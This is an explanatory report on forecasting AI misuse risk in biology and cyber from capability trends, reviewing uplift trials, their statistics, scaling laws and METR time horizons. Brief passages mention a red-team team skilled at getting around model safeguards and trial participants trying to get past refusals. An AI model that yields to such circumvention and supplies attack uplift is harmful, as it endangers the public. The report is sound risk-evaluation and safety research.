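# Forecasting AI misuse risk from capability trends when evidence of present uplift is weak

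## What does it mean to forecast misuse risk from capability trends?

Forecasting misuse risk from capability trends means using the measured improvement of AI models to estimate how much future models will help people who want to cause harm. Most of the work concerns biological weapons and cyberattacks. AI companies use such forecasts to decide when a new model needs stronger safeguards, and governments use them to decide what to require of the companies. The forecasts are contested because models score very well on written tests of biological and computing skill, while experiments in which people attempt a task with a model's help have often found small or uncertain effects.

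On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave an early public forecast of this kind to a US Senate subcommittee. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether language models could supply the specialist knowledge that biological weapons require. In the *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he reported that the models of the day could fill in some of the difficult steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He wrote that a "straightforward extrapolation" over two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that models would fill in all the missing pieces if nobody put suitable guardrails in place. Near the end of the session, he gave the dates as "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

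The testimony combines three claims, any of which could be wrong even if the others are right. One is about what models could do in 2023. It rested on experts probing the models, and Amodei described their findings only in general terms. He compared the models informally with other sources, saying that the steps in question involved knowledge people could not find on Google or in textbooks, but he cited no experiment comparing people who had a model with people who did not.

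Amodei also addressed the pace of progress, treating a model's power as roughly the product of three quantities: the number of chips used in training, growing two- to fivefold a year; the speed of each chip, doubling every one to two years; and the efficiency of the algorithms, doubling every year. Together, his figures imply growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 8,000 times over two to three years. These figures describe the inputs to a model, and even a thousandfold increase in inputs is not enough to predict how many of the missing steps the resulting model will fill in.

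The remaining claim, that better models would "greatly widen the range of actors" able to mount a large attack, had the least support, though it needed the most. It holds only if would-be attackers can get good answers out of a model and act on them, and if a lack of knowledge is what holds them back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 specialists, notes that some experts still doubt this because novices would also have to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. The claim was also conditional, so if companies add safeguards and no attack follows, the forecast is neither refuted nor confirmed.

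### The basic terms

A hypothetical experiment illustrates the field's basic terms. Two hundred people who have never repaired an engine each receive a lawnmower that will not start. Half are randomly assigned to use only the manual and the internet, and the other half may also use an AI model. Twenty of the 100 people without the model get the engine running, compared with 30 of the 100 with it. The *baseline* is what people achieve without the model, here 20%. *Uplift* is the increase in what they achieve with it, here ten percentage points.

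Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer to express uplift as performance with the model divided by performance without it. This ratio is 1.5 for the lawnmowers. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. Others use the term more loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI, when it uses the word "uplift" at all, has applied it to the improvement of one model version over another, with no human participants involved.

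A *benchmark* tests the model alone. For engines, it might be a fixed set of 300 questions about faults and their remedies, which every new model answers. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards, such as "can guide a beginner through a complete repair". According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI developers mostly express the risk they will accept as capability thresholds, whereas traditional safety management uses the severity and likelihood of harm. Because a capability threshold describes only the model, someone still has to argue that crossing it makes harm more likely.

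*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond that of the tools already available, so its size depends heavily on which tools are counted. Suppose 20 beginners in 100 can repair an engine with the manual and the internet, 30 can with an existing free chatbot, and 32 can with a new model. The new model adds twelve repairs compared with the manual and the internet, but only two compared with the chatbot. If ten successive releases each add two, and each developer compares its model only with the one before, the total rises by twenty repairs per hundred although no developer reports an increase larger than two. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be informative, but warns that relying on the comparison could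 let overall risk grow exponentially.

Developers still make such comparisons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether novices got more help with a biological planning task from a pre-launch version of Beam than from Kimi K3, a rival model. The result was not statistically significant, and the developer treated it as one input among several. Even a clear result would not have shown how much either model adds to an internet search, because the trial compared the models only with each other.

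The choice of comparison matters most for models with *open weights*, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. Amodei told the senators that a company that runs its own model can monitor how people use it, change what it will answer and revoke a user's access, but can do none of this once it releases the weights. Users can also retrain a downloaded model in ways that weaken its protections. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore holds that a comparison on the day of release does not settle how much harm the model could later enable.

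### From test scores to recorded misuse

Evidence about misuse can be ordered by how directly it measures harm: benchmarks, then trials in which people work on a computer, then trials in a physical laboratory, and finally records of actual misuse. Each kind costs more and takes longer to collect than the one before.

Benchmarks are cheap enough for a developer to rerun on every version of a model. The scores are often striking. Bengio and colleagues, for example, cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. But scores come out too high if the test questions leaked into the training data, and too low if the testers fail at *elicitation*, the work of getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools and training of its users. Benchmarks also involve no human users, so they don't show whether a beginner would know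 what to ask or recognise a wrong answer.

Computer-based trials include human users. Researchers give some participants a model and others only the internet, have everyone write a plan or a protocol, and ask experts to grade the results. These trials measure what a person can produce on paper with the model's help, but leave out manual skill, faulty equipment and the many small failures of practical work.

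Laboratory trials test people on practical work, but they take a lot of time. In the largest public trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks, or 39 four-hour sessions, to work through a series of biology tasks without human guidance. They found that using a model had no significant effect on completing the laboratory sequence. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, compares this result with a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol. The contrast suggests that a model may help much more with writing a protocol than with doing laboratory work, but it doesn't measure that difference because the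 studies also differed in other ways.

Even a laboratory trial does not closely reproduce an attack. Researchers cannot legally or ethically test the real thing, so they often use harmless substitute tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. They cannot recruit real attackers either. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run such trials and heard that students and professionals stand in for adversaries, whose motives and constraints are quite different. One interviewee added that researchers have to choose a single route to the harmful outcome for each trial, and that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others.

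Evidence that more closely reflects actual harm can also be harder to verify independently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) rates trials with expert participants as the most relevant evidence on biological risk, but notes that only Anthropic runs them and that outsiders cannot replicate them.

Recorded misuse is the most direct evidence, but it arrives last, and for a catastrophic attack it would arrive only after the catastrophe. The records are also hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues note that reports of cyber incidents rarely allow anyone to say with confidence that AI caused a trend, and that governments often classify data on how states use AI. The chain from capability to misuse is shorter in cyber than in biology, because a whole cyber operation can take place online and a model can act on a network directly. A biological plan still requires materials, a laboratory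 and someone to do the physical work.

How much a model's skill helps someone also depends on the expertise and resources they already have. CSIS compares this to a ladder with some rungs already in place. A trained expert with a laboratory may lack only what a model can supply, while a novice with the same model lacks nearly everything else. The model's benchmark score does not reflect this difference.

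### Deciding before the evidence is in

The best evidence about harm is also the slowest to produce, and new models come out in the meantime. Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Researchers cannot simply repeat such a trial for each new model, because each repetition needs new participants. Users also change. An interviewee of Paskov and colleagues distinguished how well people use a model today from how well they would use the same model after a few years of practice, which people often confuse. A trial measures the first, but a decision to release a model depends largely on the second.

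Vaccaro and colleagues suggest closing the gap with a regression. Researchers would fit past uplift results to the benchmark scores of the models involved, then predict a new model's uplift from its scores alone. They would keep human trials for spot checks and alarming predictions. The idea is sensible, but there is little data to fit. The paper's table of public evaluations has nine entries, which use different tasks and scoring, and four list no sample size.

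Companies and governments have to act on forecasts or wait. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses what an earlier international review called the "evidence dilemma": early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible. Safeguards take time to build, which favours starting early, but they also restrict capabilities used in medical research and cyber defence. Amodei acknowledged in 2023 that the testing rules he wanted could slow AI development substantially. A company that underestimates what its model can do can still tighten access later if it runs the model itself, but this doesn't help once it has released the weights.

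### Three meanings of "weak evidence"

People on both sides of the argument call the evidence of uplift weak, and they can mean quite different things by it.

Weak evidence of uplift can mean that researchers measured the effect well and found it close to zero. If 10,000 beginners worked on lawnmowers in each group, and 20% succeeded without the model and 20.5% with it, the true effect would very probably lie between about half a percentage point worse and one and a half points better. That would be good evidence that the model hardly helps. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers who claim such a result to prove it with an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect falls inside limits fixed in advance, and not to rely on a finding of "no significant difference" alone.

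Alternatively, the estimate may be imprecise. Hong and colleagues found that 4 of 77 participants with a model completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 without one. The risk ratio (the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On that measure, the data are consistent with the model doing anything from cutting the success rate to about a quarter to more than doubling it.

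Methodologists disagree about whether to guard more against false alarms or missed dangers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a strict significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, which makes false alarms rarer. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the usual 0.05 and ask for at least a 95% chance of detecting an effect large enough to matter for safety, because they regard a missed danger as the worse error. With a fixed sample size, reducing the risk of a false alarm increases the risk of missing a real effect.

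Finally, the estimate may be sound but come from a test of an old model. A perfect lawnmower trial of a 2023 chatbot would show how much that chatbot helped those beginners, but someone would still have to work out what the result implies for its successors.

Earlier uplift studies in biology have more than one of these problems. Bengio and colleagues describe their effects as absent or small and generally not statistically significant, their samples as small, and their results as quickly outdated. A precise result near zero for a current model is a reason to doubt that capability is helping attackers, at least on the task tested. An imprecise result should barely change anyone's opinion. An old result gives a starting point, but the forecaster also needs to estimate how uplift changes as models improve.

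## What have trials of uplift found, and what do null results rule out?

Most published trials of uplift have found no statistically significant effect. They differ in how large an effect they could have missed, and in what they tested: written plans, laboratory work, answers to hard biology questions and, more recently, hacking exercises.

### The planning trials of January 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), published by the US research institute RAND, describes one of the first randomised comparisons. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios, one with only the internet and two with a language model as well. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the work. Eight specialists in biology or security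 then scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale.

The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the teams without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan scored in the range labelled "satisfactory". Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of summer 2023. They added that they had not measured how far beyond, which is the information forecasters need most.

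With only four teams on one side and eight on the other, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. A team's members seem to have mattered more than whether it had a model. In one scenario, the researchers added three teams with unusual backgrounds, all with a model. Two knew little about biology or language models, and scored 1.25 and 2.12. The third, which was skilled at getting around models' safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen teams. Judging from its logs, though, its biology score seems to have come from careful reading of academic papers. Its plan was also scored without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

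One of the two models refused so many questions that the teams using it often went back to Google. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how much the models could have helped without their safeguards.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger trial, which tested individuals instead of teams. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone completed five written tasks on different stages of creating a biological threat, and specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and the students with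 GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher.

Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The study had five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants, which makes fifty possible comparisons. At the usual 5% level, two or three would look significant even if the model had no effect. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons, but it also makes real effects harder to detect. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested total accuracy alone.

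The same data can therefore give a null or a positive result, depending on how many hypotheses the analyst chooses to test. Like Vaccaro and colleagues, OpenAI worried more about missed dangers than false alarms, and argued that the usual conventions suit this field poorly.

OpenAI also learned that dangerous biological information was easier to find online than it had expected. Because bioterrorism is still rare, the company suspected that the main obstacle was getting laboratory access or practical expertise, neither of which a written test can measure.

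### Into the laboratory

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tried to measure practical skill directly in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The task was a common three-day procedure in which bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five people could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet.

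Three of the five participants with the model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without. Chemical analysis confirmed the product for three participants with the model and two without. If the model had no effect, a first-attempt gap this large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed any difference.

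The researchers' observations in the pilot were more useful than its counts. In an earlier version, volunteers could speak to ChatGPT and show it their equipment on video, and it often told them to press a red button that their machines did not have. Written tests of biological knowledge would not reveal that problem. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that formal significance testing does not suit such studies because people and settings vary too much. They recommended that researchers describe in detail where a model helps and where it misleads. That is sensible for a pilot, but a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold also needs to know how much the model helps, and ten people are too few to show this.

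They also advised choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without the model, since a task most people can already do leaves little room for improvement. The largest laboratory trial had the opposite problem because almost nobody in either group could complete the task.

Hong and colleagues ran that trial for Active Site, a research nonprofit. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, but few had much laboratory experience. Everyone was trained for four hours in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. For the next eight weeks, 77 people could use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use the internet but not language models. The models ran without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests.

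Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find their own protocols and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Scientists then judged whether each sample met the criteria for success, without knowing which group it came from.

The researchers decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing all three core tasks, which together resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four people with models and five without did so, giving a risk ratio of 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. But the group with models did slightly better on most individual tasks, according to Active Site's figures.

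| Task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in cell growing came closest, with a p-value of 0.059. It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, where 80% of those with models succeeded and 62.5% of those without. That comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment, and those who stayed may differ between the groups. The group with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

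### Why the pooled estimate leans positive

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that access to the models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. If the assumptions of the analysis hold, the true value has a 95% probability of lying inside it. The upper limit happens to match the one for the main outcome.

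The pooled estimate, a ratio of 1.4, uses far more information than the same trial's main outcome, a ratio of 0.79, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The main outcome depends on nine people, and it counts someone who completed two core tasks and narrowly failed the third the same as someone who never got started. If two more people in the group with models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18. In the cell-growing task alone, 53 people succeeded with models and 42 without, and the pooled analysis uses all of them.

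The method is a hierarchical model, which lets the effect of AI access vary between tasks but assumes that the effects are similar to a degree estimated from the data. It also allows for some participants being more capable than others across all tasks. The estimate for a task with many successes and failures, such as growing cells, depends mostly on that task's own data. A task with few successes gives an imprecise estimate by itself, so the model pulls that estimate towards the average of the other tasks. For the core sequence, this produced a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI access helped. For a typical new task, that probability was about 85%.

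One reason to give the pooled estimate less weight than the main outcome is that the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Another is that it assumes help with one task is informative about help with another, which may not hold for the tasks that matter most. DNA assembly was one of the hardest core tasks, and the group with models did slightly worse on it. An attacker who needs every step to work gains little from extra help with the easiest steps.

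The researchers also split the tasks after pipetting into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is much weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would give, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a group that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. A separate analysis avoids this problem by using the furthest step each person reached. It put the probability that the models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. A modest benefit looks more likely than none, although the trial did not establish one.

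### What nine finishers can rule out

To get from "no significant effect" to "no effect", a trial has to exclude every effect large enough to matter.

The Active Site trial rules out some large effects, but its confidence interval is wide. Applied to the baseline success rate of 6.6%, the interval runs from below 2% to about 17%, more than double the baseline.

If the models made no difference, each of the nine finishers would be about equally likely to come from either group, like a coin toss, and the chance that exactly four came from the group with models would be about 25%. If the models doubled the success rate, about two-thirds of finishers should come from that group, and the chance of exactly four would be about 10%. If they tripled it, that chance would be about 4%.

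The result therefore favours no effect over a doubling by about 2.4 to 1, and over a tripling by about 6 to 1. Someone who thought no effect and a doubling equally likely before the trial should now put the probability of a doubling at about 29%. The same calculation for a tripling gives about 14%. The trial is evidence against both effects but doesn't rule out either.

The trial provided so little evidence about a doubling because it had low *statistical power*, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues had aimed for 90%. Their pilot simulations suggested that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them, or about 14 people versus 31. Outside forecasters expected lower rates, but still far higher than those observed.

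When almost everyone fails, one or two people can change the result. At the internet group's completion rate of 6.6%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a near doubling to about 12% (an odds ratio of 2) and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17% (an odds ratio of 3). With five finishers in the internet group, the group with models would have needed thirteen for a significant result. A new trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from this baseline.

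Active Site attributes the low completion rates to the difficulty of the tasks, the short time and the participants' inexperience. Combining the tasks into one outcome lowered the rate further, because if only 18% of people can assemble the DNA and 12% can produce the virus, very few can do both. An easier outcome could have given a more precise estimate, but it would have resembled the feared scenario less closely.

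Those who find the trial reassuring have a good case. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, all the materials, eight weeks of paid time and models without their usual classifiers, whereas real attackers would have to obtain their own laboratory and materials. Even with these advantages, the large improvement the researchers had planned for did not appear. The participants with models also became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping them. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

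However, the result covers only one threat model, in which a novice works alone on a particular set of laboratory procedures. It doesn't show how much the same models would help a group, a trained biologist or someone pursuing a different route to harm. The participants also attempted the core tasks separately, so the completion rates don't show how many novices could carry out a whole project.

Elicitation was also limited. Participants had only four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavier users were more successful at growing cells. This counts against the idea that people simply needed to use the models more, but it is not conclusive, because people who are struggling may also ask more questions. Better tools could also make a difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review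 of the field, notes that software that lets a model plan, call other programs and act on the results can make it more capable than the model alone. The participants used general-purpose chatbots, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The reason people failed at DNA assembly may be the most useful detail for a forecaster. The models frequently suggested incorrect sequences and reagents. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. Because this was a failure of knowledge and analysis, a better model could remove it without any improvement in its users' manual skill.

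### Large gains on written problems

In the same month as the Active Site paper, another group reported a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants could use several leading models in one condition and only the internet in the other. Access to the models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes novices with access as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The ratio of the accuracy rates is about 3.5.

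On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without. Experts using only the internet scored 22%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have done better with more time.

The study has weaknesses that the Active Site trial avoids. Ten participants without a scientific background answered most of the written questions, alternating between the two conditions in a fixed rather than random order. The other 47 had scientific training and programming experience, and typically did one coding task each. A few participants found some of the questions and answers online. But these flaws seem unlikely to explain all of such a large gap, which appeared on seven of the eight benchmarks.

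The exception was a long virology design problem, on which participants scored 53% with models and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given participants the key scientific paper. Participants therefore didn't have to find the right source, which may be the step where models would have helped most. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this benchmark, so its result is hard to interpret.

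Differences between models cannot explain the contrast with the laboratory trial, because both studies used much the same ones, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The average benchmark gain, 3.5-fold, would have raised completion of the laboratory sequence from 6.6% to about 23%, well above the most that the main outcome allows, 17%. The benchmark gain therefore did not carry over in full, but how much of it did is uncertain, because a twofold gain would still fit the data.

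One explanation is that laboratory work requires *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people learn by doing or watching and that written advice conveys poorly. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and argues that language models can put into words much of what such projects require.

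The Active Site results give some support to doubts about the tacit-knowledge barrier. Growing human cells was supposed to be difficult without a mentor, yet 55% of the novices managed it with only the internet. But if people can learn such skills from online videos, a language model has less to add. The doubts are therefore a reason to worry about determined novices in general, and only partly about AI.

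The benchmark study also suggests that novices don't get the full benefit of the models they use. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with access to models scored 25%. The best model alone often outscored novices with models on the other benchmarks, but not always. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. An uplift trial measures how well a person and a model perform together, so the effect can be small because the model is weak or because the person uses it badly. Poor use may become less of a problem as people gain experience or as models need less direction, even if the models' knowledge does not improve.

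### Later and larger trials

Sample sizes have grown since 2024. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model on 527 non-experts, who wrote hypothetical plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The researchers, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, assigned participants to three groups. One group planned with only the internet, and another with the model from the start. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

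Gupta and colleagues set their threshold for material uplift in advance. Plans had to improve on at least one measure by at least a tenth of the scale, and the improvement had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These conditions had to hold both for plans written from scratch with the model and for plans revised with it. Only the radiological plans met the threshold. Amazon then added safeguards in that field, and the model fell below the threshold when retested.

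For biology, this null result is more informative than RAND's, because 139 people took part in the biological arm alone and the criterion includes a minimum effect size. But the criterion is so strict that a model could greatly help people write new plans and still fail to meet it if it added little to existing ones. In at least one field, the researchers found significant effects in opposite directions for these two kinds of help. "No material uplift" therefore means that the model did not meet all the conditions together, which does not show that its effect was negligible.

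The trial also shows that judging a model by its output alone can be misleading. Graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of the biological cases, nearly twice the researchers' 10% threshold. Yet people who received that instruction did not produce materially better plans than people using a search engine.

In cyber, RAND ran a randomised trial between September 2025 and January 2026, commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports that 157 participants with different levels of skill attempted a series of hacking challenges, half of them with access to AI tools. The uplift was not statistically significant. Participants generally struggled even with AI assistance and almost never solved the harder challenges.

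RAND published that summary of the results in June 2026 in a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026), which reached a much more worrying conclusion. The study compared AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves, with humans. It found that AI as of April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise.

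The two findings are consistent. The trial measured how much a person gains from an assistant, and a novice who does not understand the assistant's advice gains little. An agent that can do the work itself removes that limit. In the benchmark study, some novices would have done better by copying the model's answers, an early sign that the user can be the limiting factor. A null result from people using chatbots therefore sets no upper limit on what they could achieve with agents. In biology the limit lasts longer because someone still has to do the physical work, although automated laboratories could weaken it.

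### Do the trials test the wrong people?

Most of these trials test novices. A common objection is that help to people with some expertise matters more, because they are much closer to being able to cause serious harm. Hong and colleagues point out that such people can also make better use of a model, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift may depend on what users already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A trial of undergraduates who have never held a pipette may therefore not show how much AI would help a skilled chemist who has never worked with viruses.

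A model can raise beginners' success rate by a larger ratio than experts' and still add more successes among experts. Suppose 60 of 100 trained mechanics can repair a difficult engine alone and 80 can with a model, while for beginners the numbers are 1 and 3. The model triples the beginners' success rate and raises the mechanics' by only a third, but it enables 20 more mechanics per hundred to make the repair, compared with two more beginners. A trial that reports only ratios would make beginners look like the greater concern.

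The reason to study novices is that there are far more of them than experts. In the engine example, beginners would account for most of the additional repairs if more than ten of them attempted one for every mechanic who did. Few people have advanced training in the relevant biology, and very few of those want to cause mass harm. If the need for expertise has kept the number of capable attackers low, a model that supplies expertise to even a small fraction of novices could change the risk more than one that makes experts somewhat better. Which group matters more depends on how many people in each would attempt an attack, which uplift trials do not measure.

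There is little direct evidence on experts. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained more than three times as much accuracy as students, but the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a special version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards. The experts' larger gain appears to support the objection, but it could come from their knowledge, from the lack of refusals or from both. The students were also older and more experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

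RAND's 2024 study is no more decisive. The two teams with the least background in biology and language models did badly despite having a model, which fits the objection. But the best-scoring team also lacked biological expertise, and it made up for this largely by reading the academic literature. Hong and colleagues found no link between prior experience and benefit in the cell-growing task, but they were unlikely to find one because they had recruited only people with little experience.

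Neither laboratory trial enrolled trained biologists. Anthropic has reported clearer gains in its trials with experts, but those tested written work. Active Site has proposed extending its laboratory method to people with more training, such as PhD students. Low completion rates would be less of a problem with them.

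## How are capability trends projected forward?

Developers have since replaced most of the models tested in the trials. To estimate what later models will be able to do, forecasters usually score a series of past models on the same tests, fit a curve to the results and extend it. They can plot the scores against computing power or time, and can use one test or hundreds. All of these methods forecast test performance, and higher scores may not mean more help for a would-be attacker.

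### From computing power to test scores

The oldest method starts with training. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its *loss* is a measure of how badly it predicts. A *scaling law* is an equation that gives the loss from the size of the model and the amount of text used to train it. Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known version in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

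Here N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers estimate the constants by training many smaller models. If α is 0.3, for example, a tenfold increase in parameters halves the part of the loss that comes from the model's limited size, and a hundredfold increase cuts it to a quarter. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a given computing budget can calculate the best balance of model size and training text, and the loss to expect.

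Scaling laws have held over many orders of magnitude of computing power, but no capability threshold mentions loss. Forecasters therefore need a second curve, from some measure of ability to the score on a test. They usually choose an S-shaped one because a score cannot go below zero or above 100%:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b))

In this formula, x measures ability, and the forecaster chooses a and b to fit past results. Suppose a model scores 50% and then improves in equal steps, each adding 1 to ax + b. Its score rises to 73%, then 88%, then 95%. The gains shrink even though the model is improving at a constant rate, so a flattening score near the top of a test is poor evidence that progress has slowed.

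Computing power has become an awkward starting point for forecasts because developers rarely disclose how much they used for their best models, and some turn the same amount into much better models than others do. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) proposed *observational scaling laws*, which start from published test scores instead. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best separates the models. This combination accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. Ruan and colleagues interpreted it as a general capability factor. A forecaster can relate this factor to computing power within each family of models, and relate scores on a new benchmark to the factor across all families. However, models from a new family must be tested on several benchmarks before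 the method can predict anything about that family.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of combining these ideas. Two predicted a benchmark score directly from computing power or release date. The other four first predicted a model's general ability, then used that to predict the score. They measured general ability by either the capability factor or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

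They tested the methods on 38 existing models and six benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by date and fitted each method to the earliest group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, counting only models that were the best of their time.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from release date | Starting from computing power |
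|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the capability factor | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The two most accurate methods started from a model's release date. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that this date captures both growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms. Anyone who extends a trend over time is therefore assuming that both will continue at their past pace. The test was also easier than the real task, because some of the predictions looked only about two months ahead, while a company that needs time to build safeguards may want a forecast for a year or more.

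### Time horizons

METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability in human working time. A model's *time horizon* is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, often 50%. This is easier to interpret than a benchmark score of, say, 70%, which means little to someone who has never seen the questions.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts success from the human time. The curve uses the logarithm of that time, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. It can be written as:

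probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−k(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so h is the time horizon.

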